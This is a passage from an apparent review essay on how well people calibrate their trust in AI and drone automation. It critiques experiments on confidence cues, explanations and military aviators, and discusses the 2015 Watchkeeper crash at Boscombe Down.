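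But any sensible observer reports more targets when targets are more common. Each student saw 24 clear images at each confidence level. At 25% confidence, 18 of them had no target, which gives about 4.7 false alarms per student. At 75% confidence, only 6 had no target, which gives about 3.8. The false-alarm rate therefore more than doubled between 25% and 75% confidence, while the number of false alarms fell.

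### Predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada tried to show confidence only when it would improve a person's decision. Their program, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator or Pred-RC, runs before each choice between doing a task by hand and giving it to an AI:

1. It estimates p, the probability that the AI will succeed at this task.
2. It predicts the probability that the person will choose the AI if she sees no cue, and the probability that she will choose it if she sees one.
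3. It calculates the gap between each prediction and p.
4. It shows the cue if this would shrink the gap by more than a set threshold. A higher threshold means fewer cues.

(The inequality printed in the paper for step 4 points the other way, but this version matches the paper's explanation and examples.)

In one published example, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The program predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would choose the AI without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The cue would therefore reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's chance of choosing it from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. The program showed the cue, and the participant chose the AI.

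In a task unrelated to drones, participants transcribed 60 images of distorted letters and digits, like those websites use to block bots. For each image, they chose whether to type the characters themselves or let an AI do it. The AI was right about 90% of the time on one style of image, 60% on another and never on two others. Fukuchi and Yamada mixed the styles so that the AI was right half the time overall. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer.

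To predict people's choices, Fukuchi and Yamada first collected data from 151 people who saw cues on a random selection of images. Depending on the person, this was anywhere from none of the images to all of them. They used these data to train a neural network that takes into account which images a person has seen, which cues appeared and what she chose. At its best, it predicted about 82% of choices correctly. They then tested the whole program on 52 new people, and scored their choices with the formula

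F = 2 × (times the person chose the AI and it was right) / (times she chose the AI + times the AI was right)

A perfect score is 1. Someone who always chose the AI would score 2 × 30 / (60 + 30) ≈ 0.67.

Scores fell as cues became rarer when the cues appeared at random, but hardly changed when Pred-RC chose the timing, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Both methods used the same cue, so this is some of the best evidence that timing matters. But Fukuchi and Yamada didn't randomly assign people to the two methods. The random-cue group was the 151 people from the earlier data collection, who may have differed from the 52 newcomers in the Pred-RC group.

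Pred-RC led people to similar choices with fewer cues, but the experiment doesn't show that occasional cues are better than constant ones. In the random-cue group, people did best when they saw the AI's confidence on nearly every image. Using fewer cues matters if each one interrupts the operator, as a spoken warning would, but much less if the cue is a number beside the button she is about to press.

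Okamura and Yamada's program waits for wrong choices before it shows a cue. Pred-RC can show one before any wrong choice, and it can treat an AI's failure on one kind of image as more relevant to similar images than to different ones. But it needs far more data. The 151 people made about 9,000 choices with one AI at one task, and a drone with new software would probably need new data.

Unlike the pothole program, Pred-RC also doesn't account for how well the person can do the task herself. Fukuchi and Yamada's participants were right 84.4% of the time by hand. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of success, and a cue would raise a participant's chance of choosing it from 40% to 60%. Pred-RC would show the cue because it brings her reliance closer to 70%. But her expected accuracy would fall from 79% to 76%, because the cue shifts work from her to the less accurate AI. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge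 this limitation, and two participants said they had used the AI when they were unsure of their own answers.

Pred-RC can also fail when its prediction is wrong. One participant gave the AI three images in a row, watched it fail each time, and then switched to typing. By the fifth image, Pred-RC should have predicted that she would distrust the AI, but it gave a 96% chance that she would choose it. So it showed no cue, and she typed the answer herself, although the AI would have got it right.

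### Machines that assess themselves

A confidence display can help only if the confidence is accurate. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compares two image classifiers that both named objects such as cats and ships correctly 80% of the time, but differed in how accurate their confidence was. The "Unaware" classifier took its confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen label, which was often high even when the label was wrong. The "Aware" classifier used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

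Sixteen engineers and scientists took part, eight in each of two rounds, and each worked with both classifiers. No drones were involved. For each of 50 images, the screen showed whether the classifier was requesting help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the image herself. In the first round, the classifier requested help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by 5 points whenever the participant refused a request and rose by 5 points whenever she labeled an image without a request. In the second round, a model used a prediction of her trust to determine when the classifier requested help.

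Participants reported about 34% more trust in the Aware classifier in the first round and 52% more in the second. These figures measure how much participants trusted the classifier, not how well that trust matched its accuracy. Both classifiers labelled images equally well, so a large rise in trust might reduce a participant's under-trust or lead to over-trust.

The researchers measured reliance separately. These are the first-round averages per 50 images:

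| | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was wrong and the person didn't step in | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Classifier was right and the person stepped in anyway | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell by about half. A general rise in trust in the Aware classifier can't explain both drops, because it would have led people to step in less often and miss more of the classifier's mistakes.

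Participants may still not have understood the Aware classifier any better. Someone who obeys every request for help and otherwise does nothing will make better decisions if the requests come at the right moments. To test for understanding, the researchers could have hidden the requests at the end and asked participants to predict which images the classifier would get wrong.

The higher trust could also be justified. A classifier that requests help at the right times is more useful than one that doesn't, even if their labels are equally accurate. An operator might correctly place 80% trust in a drone's pothole reports and 95% trust in its requests for help.

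### Information before the task starts

A robot's self-assessment can also come before the task. In the online experiment in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), which involved no drone, operators received a prediction of how well the robot would cross a simulated grid. The researchers measured trust through self-reports and through how operators divided control between themselves and the robot. The prediction brought operators' trust closer to the robot's proficiency and improved performance, but self-reported trust rose only slightly. The same group later worked on self-assessments triggered by events during the task, in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024).

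General information about an AI's limits seems to do less. Ventura and colleagues gave participants one of five introductions to the skin-lesion classifier. One showed that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's answer about the same lesion. Compared with the introduction that had no examples, it affected ratings of individual predictions but not overall trust. Participants' calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases.

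Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases a person saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, and concluded that experience matters more than information. Part of this difference comes from how calibration is measured. If everyone rated their trust at 70% whatever they saw, people whose cases included more AI errors would still look worse calibrated.

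### Explanations for attacks on drones

Explanations might help operators recognise bad advice, but they might also make it more convincing. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The data came from drones and their ground stations, but the 57 participants, who all had some experience of AI, reviewed incidents afterwards and did not fly.

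A third of the participants saw only the detector's verdict on each incident. Another third also had a dashboard of charts showing what had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The remaining third got the same kinds of information by asking a chatbot. Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts, of which the detector had classified 14 correctly and 6 wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after they used the interface.

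They used two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all such wrong first answers

Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong:

RSR = correct first answers kept despite the AI's wrong answer / all such correct first answers

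Suppose an operator's first answer is wrong on 6 of the 14 alerts that the detector got right, and she corrects 3 of them. Her RAIR is 3/6 = 0.5. On the 6 alerts that the detector got wrong, she is right at first on 4 but keeps only 1 of those answers, so her RSR is 1/4 = 0.25. She started with 12 correct answers (8 + 4) and finishes with 12 (11 + 1). The advice led her to correct three mistakes and make three new ones, which her accuracy alone would not show.

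| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People given explanations abandoned more of their correct judgements. People without an explanation kept 57% of the correct first answers that the detector contradicted, compared with only 11% for people with the chatbot.

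The evidence is less certain than the published tests suggest. Nguyen and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for several differences among the three groups, but most of their test statistics are several times larger than they should be for 57 people with the published averages and spreads. The analysis may have treated several scores from each person as independent.

If we count each person once, the gap in RSR between the chatbot and no explanation is still more than three standard errors. The gap between the chatbot and the dashboard is only about one and a half standard errors, so the chatbot may not be worse than the dashboard. The rise in RAIR is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

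Accuracy improved with explanations. The chatbot group scored 71% and the dashboard group 74%, but someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%. Most of the benefit may have come from agreeing more often with a detector that was usually right, rather than from telling good verdicts from bad ones.

Trust ratings did not reveal a problem, since they were almost the same for the chatbot (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent text makes advice easier to accept without checking. They propose requiring operators to link the AI's claim to a specific trend in the charts before confirming a countermeasure.

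The experiment was also a hard test for explanations. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose alerts for which the detector's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right, including some where it was wrong with high confidence. Explanations might have misled fewer people if the detector's confidence had been more accurate.

Ding and colleagues had a similar problem with their advice chatbot. The most common kind of explanation meant to correct over-trust raised the program's estimate of the person's trust in 7 of 10 cases. Another measure, used whenever the program detected a mismatch, left that estimate unchanged at 21 of 26 steps with over-trust. Both results come from only 15 sessions, none of which involved drones.

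### A fair test of timing against content

These studies changed what people saw, when they saw it, or both, and they used different tasks. A fair test would vary timing and content separately in one drone simulator and randomly assign people across all the combinations during the same period.

In the pothole task, the content could be either a fact about the drone ("The drone is right about half the time in this weather") or advice ("In this weather, people usually do better by hand"). Each message could follow one of four schedules:

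- constantly, from the start of the storm
- once, when the storm begins
- after the program detects repeated wrong choices
- at the same checkpoints as a partner in the group that gets messages after wrong choices, whatever the participant herself has chosen

The partner schedule provides the control that the pothole experiments lacked. Both people see the same number of messages at the same points in the flight, but only one person's messages respond to her own choices. If they improve equally, detecting over-trust adds nothing. The partner may see a message after a good choice, when Okamura and Yamada's "This choice might not be a good idea" would be false, but both messages above are true throughout the storm.

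Manual rates in the first pothole experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Researchers would need about 63 people on each schedule, or roughly 250 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between two schedules. Finding out whether the best schedule depends on the message would take about four times as many people. Participants should also estimate the drone's reliability and their own before and after the storm, so researchers can tell whether they recalibrated or just obeyed.

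## Professional aviators and real operations

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and 40% of the volunteers in the first pothole experiment flew too far off course to finish. Military crews train for months, follow written procedures and are held accountable for a lost aircraft. They might judge automation better than volunteers do, or just differently. A few studies have tested military personnel in simulators, with 13 to 22 professionals in each.

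### Do aviators use the automation they say they trust?

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared what 17 US Army aviators said about automation with how much they used it. The aviators had flown about 2,200 hours on average. At a computer, they did four aviation tasks at once: tracking a target with a joystick, monitoring systems, handling communications and managing resources. They didn't supervise a drone.

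Automation could take over any of these tasks. Aviators could switch it on whenever they liked, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which they call compliance. These prompts were not alerts about faults or targets. Reliance was the share of time that the automation was on.

Each aviator did four five-minute trials, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation. Before the trials, six questions measured their general readiness to trust automation. After each trial, a 12-item checklist measured their trust in the automation they had just used.

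Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also trusted this automation more. Each extra point on the general trust questionnaire was associated with about 1.4 more points on the checklist of trust in this automation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.7. But neither score predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted prompts. Ranes and colleagues report only p-values for these links, all above 0.38, and not effect sizes.

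The task made much more difference. This table shows how often aviators switched the automation on without a prompt, out of 68 trials.

| Task | Trials with unprompted use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 | 87% |
| Tracking a target | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 24 | 35% |

Aviators also rated their workload higher when they accepted a prompt (20.8 on average) than when they didn't (15.9). Task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on, but using it didn't make the work feel any easier.

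Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone are not enough to predict whether aviators will use automation. That is sensible advice, but their experiment can't show that trust has no effect on use. If the true link between trust and use were as strong as the correlation of 0.45 in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a simple comparison of 17 people would fail to detect it more than half the time.

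The researchers also found no evidence that aviators used the 90% reliable automation more than the 70% reliable automation. Using both versions makes sense if each did better than a busy aviator would by hand, which the researchers didn't measure, so this result isn't necessarily a sign of poor calibration. Ranes and colleagues similarly suggest that aviators considered both "good enough".

Bigger failures did lower trust scores on the same checklist in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance, Workload* (2025). In that experiment, 20 students did a similar set of tasks while the automation failed for up to three minutes of a six-minute trial, in as many as three tasks at once. But the students couldn't choose when to use the automation, which ran whenever it was working, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used it less after losing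 trust in it.

### Serving drone operators

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 professional operators of the US Army's Gray Eagle or Shadow drones in the Army's own simulator for those aircraft. For an hour, each operator searched a crowded area for a high-value target and checked alerts from a new system for finding enemy armoured vehicles. The system's errors were false alarms, and it was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

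Two trust questionnaires after the mission, including the 12-item checklist, showed no significant difference between the groups. (The printed test statistic for the checklist, 3.0, doesn't fit its p-value of 0.77, and is probably a misprint for 0.30.)

Operators with the better system did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it rather than themselves when unsure. Both statements appear to come from a questionnaire whose overall score didn't differ, so these differences may be due to chance.

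Wilson and colleagues wanted a reliable way to produce high and low trust for later research, and concluded that their method needed more work. With 11 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller but important effect. Operators may also have had little evidence to judge the system by, since one who checked ten alerts would have found one false alarm with the better system and three with the worse one. The researchers recorded how operators used the system but didn't report the results, so the study doesn't show whether anyone acted on alerts too readily.

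The operators took part in the evening, most after a working day of more than 12 hours. Those who felt most tired showed the largest difference in trust between the two systems, 5.0 points compared with 0.4 for the least tired. Wilson and colleagues infer that tired operators pay more attention to a system's accuracy. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four in each group on average. The researchers also based these levels on how tired people felt after the mission, and an hour of checking false alarms might have tired them.

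### Fighter pilots with four drones

In the laboratory, when one machine makes errors, people often trust the others less too, as Jackson found with two drones. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether fighter pilots do the same. According to Dolan, the participants were 13 active and retired pilots who had experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35.

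Mator and Piper presented the design of a simulator experiment in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the team was still collecting data. Each pilot supervised four drones in six scenarios from a fighter cockpit simulator. In four of them, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilots chose one drone to attack a ground target, and they also rated their trust and workload.

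One drone's error didn't significantly lower pilots' trust in the other three. This result differs from those of Jackson's experiment and most of the gauge experiments. Lyons and his colleagues suggest that experienced operators can judge each machine separately. Pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone. Giving the drones two different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed had no clear effect on trust.

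Expertise is only one possible explanation, because the experiment had no group of novices. The error was also mild. A drone that briefly falls out of position and recovers gives a pilot less reason to become generally suspicious than a gauge monitor that is wrong 30% of the time. The headset message helped pilots keep track of which drone had erred, whereas a student watching eight gauges has to remember without help which one the monitor got wrong. With only 13 pilots, a comparison of each pilot's own ratings would probably not detect a drop in trust smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result with other groups.

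A pilot's choice of drone for the attack doesn't show whether the pilot has lost some trust in all four drones or only in the one that lagged. In both cases the pilot has to pick a drone and will probably avoid the one that lagged. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by the pilots' ratings, or by also letting pilots choose to make the attack themselves.

On a real mission, where drones may share the same faults, pilots who judge each one separately could over-trust the rest.

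### Pilots and novices in the same cockpit

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. CAE, the simulation company that employs Scielzo and Lin, funded the study. Participants flew an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones that were looking for enemy air defences. In each mission, the tablet combined the drones' sensor data to show how likely each of five signals was to be a real target rather than a decoy. Participants could check each drone's data before deciding, and a message afterwards showed whether they had been right.

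Trust depended heavily on the system's accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.8 in missions where the first three or all five recommendations were right, and 2.4 in missions where the first three or all five were wrong. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored people's trust, and that later changes in accuracy made little difference.

The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. A mission that begins with three correct recommendations has more correct recommendations in total than one that begins with three wrong ones. The researchers compared averages over whole missions, so someone whose trust dropped sharply after the fourth recommendation could still have a high average. Plotting trust before and after the change would show whether people had adjusted. The paper's table and text also give different orders for the recommendations in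 two of the four missions, although the results make more sense with the order in the text.

Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.48 with how often people followed recommendations. This can be consistent with the Army result because Scielzo and Lin combined missions with good and bad recommendations. People trusted and followed the good recommendations more, which would produce a correlation even if more trusting people were no more likely than others to follow a given recommendation.

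Scielzo and Lin don't report whether pilots calibrated their trust better than novices, though their study could have shown this directly. They report that pilots were more inclined to trust technology in general, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.58 for novices. The pilots were also much older, averaging 50 compared with 33, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

### Simulated failures and filmed ones

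A simulator can also mislead researchers if its drones look or behave unlike real ones. In *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation*, Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues (2023) planned to test this by comparing simulated flights with film of real ones. They say that simulated collisions and losses of communication produced the same trust ratings as film in their earlier work. The new experiment would extend the comparison to drones that stray from their path.

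The 2023 paper describes a planned study using 16 videos and has no sample or results. Two kinds of drone, one in a protective cage and one with exposed propellers, would each fly a real course and a simulated copy of it. In each setting, each drone would stay on the path, stray by less than 0.25 metres, stray further, or hit a wall. Online participants would watch either the real or the simulated flights, imagine working with one of the drones on a mapping mission, and fill in trust questionnaires.

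Rezaei Khavas and colleagues planned to treat a high p-value as a sign that film and simulation produce similar trust. But a small experiment can easily give a high p-value even when the two differ. Suppose trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and film lowers trust by half a point compared with simulation. With ten people watching each kind of video, a test at their 10% significance level would miss the difference nearly four times in five.

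To show that the ratings match, researchers should decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. If the limit is half a point, they would need roughly 100 people for film and 100 for simulation.

Even a close match wouldn't show that an operator would take over at the same moment in a real flight, because the viewers don't control the drone, have no other work to do and can't get hurt. The experiment tests only whether simulated failures look convincing. Rahimzadagan, Vahs and colleagues (2024) put more at stake by having 46 people fly a real drone over an obstacle course, where its failures cost them money. Repeating that course in a simulator, with the same failures and losses, would be a better test of whether simulator results apply to real drones.

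### The Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down

Accident inquiries examine real operations in detail, but their evidence about trust is hard to interpret. On 2 November 2015, a British Army Watchkeeper drone crashed on landing at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes how the crew used the drone's automation in the minutes before the crash.

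A Watchkeeper's crew send commands from a ground station, and the drone's computer moves the flight controls. During landing, the computer also checks for problems, such as the drone drifting off its approach path, and aborts the landing if it detects one. The crew can override many of these checks individually, or select "Master Override", after which the drone continues landing whatever the checks detect, unless the crew abort.

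That afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The radar equipment that normally guides the landing wasn't working, so the drone had to use GPS. Following their reference cards, the crew overrode one check because cloud can trigger false warnings that the drone is too close to the ground.

The drone abandoned its first two approaches, each time displaying a message that the landing status had timed out. The crew discussed this with the officer who had authorised the flight and then selected Master Override. On the third approach, when the drone was 23 feet above the runway, its tail surfaces moved and its nose dropped to 35 degrees below level. It hit the ground just over 100 metres short of the planned touchdown point. Nobody was hurt.

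The crew switched off the automatic safety checks and the drone crashed, but over-trust is only one possible explanation. The crew were dealing with two kinds of automation, one that lands the drone and one that aborts the landing. They may have trusted the landing system, or they may have thought the checks were raising false alarms. They may also have doubted both and still considered another failed approach more dangerous. Guidance recommended Master Override when going around again could put lives at greater risk.

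Other circumstances could also have influenced the crew. Their landing slot ended at 16:00, ten minutes after the crash, and the forecast gave a 40% chance of fog after 17:00. But the drone had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. According to the inquiry's narrative, the crew acted to make sure the drone wouldn't abort again, but that doesn't show how likely they thought the landing was to succeed.

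Okamura and Yamada's rule doesn't apply here, because it requires an operator who could do the whole task by hand. This crew could choose when and how the automation would try to land the drone, but couldn't land it themselves. They were also following procedures, so some of their choices reflect the instructions on their reference cards more than their own beliefs.

According to the narrative, the captain and the authorising officer thought before the flight that the bad weather was a chance to show two newly qualified crew members how the system worked in such conditions, and to let them gain confidence in it. Whether that would improve their calibration depends on how reliable the system was in fog, since a smooth landing might have raised their trust too far.

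Another Watchkeeper had crashed in Wales in October 2014. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* describes the official finding that the system wrongly registered a landing during the final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. The Defence Safety Authority told the Boscombe Down panel to look for similarities between the two accidents. Finding a software error can explain a crash without showing whether the crew trusted the drone too much.

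### Why inquiries rarely establish trust

Crews don't normally record before each landing how likely they think the automation is to succeed. Investigators can ask them after an accident what they believed, but by then the crew know what happened and may remember having more doubts than they did. The Boscombe Down panel's instructions covered the cause of the crash, the crew's training, the weather limits and the documents available to the crew, but not the crew's trust in the automation.

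Knowing the outcome also affects how others judge a decision. If the third approach had succeeded, the same choice might have looked like a sensible response to a nuisance message. To judge whether crews use an override too readily, investigators would need to know how often crews have used it in similar conditions and landed safely. Most of those flights don't appear in accident reports because nothing went wrong.

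Investigators often don't know how reliable the automation is. A drone might have landed 30 times in fog without an accident, but that record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. If its crew thought the chance of failure was 1%, investigators couldn't tell from the record whether the crew was over-trusting the drone or was right.

Successful takeovers are just as hard to interpret. In December 2020, both engines of a Tekever AR5 drone stopped while it was circling near Lydd Airport in Kent. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2 G TEKV*, the UK report on the incident, describes how a pilot on the ground who could see the aircraft took control and landed it without damage. This shows that a person can recover from such a failure, but even an operator who trusts the automation far too much has a reason to step in when both engines stop. Cases where the automation is failing gradually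 and still looks normal reveal more about trust.

There are also reports of under-trust in the field. Wilson and colleagues write that some Army operators land the Shadow drone manually instead of using its highly reliable automatic landing system, although manual landing involves a complicated checklist and more chances for error. They give no figures for how often this happens or how the two methods compare. Operators might distrust the automatic system, but they might also want to stay in practice in case it fails.

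### What direct field evidence would require

There is very little direct evidence about how well crews calibrate their trust in drones on real missions. The studies and interviews closest to operations mostly concern crewed aircraft or future drones. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) examines what influenced test pilots' trust in a system that stops crewed aircraft from flying into the ground. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a US Navy tactics instructor argues that pilots need to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. That much trust would be warranted only if the drones turn out to be as dependable as people.

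Researchers have begun to look for measures of trust that don't depend on pilots' memories. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) criticises earlier studies for relying largely on subjective ratings analysed afterwards. It examines whether objective signs of trust can be measured during a dogfight, through an experiment in which nine evaluation pilots took part in dogfights in a crewed aircraft with autonomous capabilities.

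A simpler method would be to ask crews to estimate the chance of success before every automatic landing, then record whether it succeeded. If they regularly estimated 99%, about 3 landings in 300 should fail. Nine failures would be strong evidence that they over-trusted the system. The researchers would have to group landings by weather and equipment, because a good record in clear skies could hide over-trust in fog. They would also need to count landings that a crew took over or aborted, since the most doubtful cases would otherwise be missing from the record.
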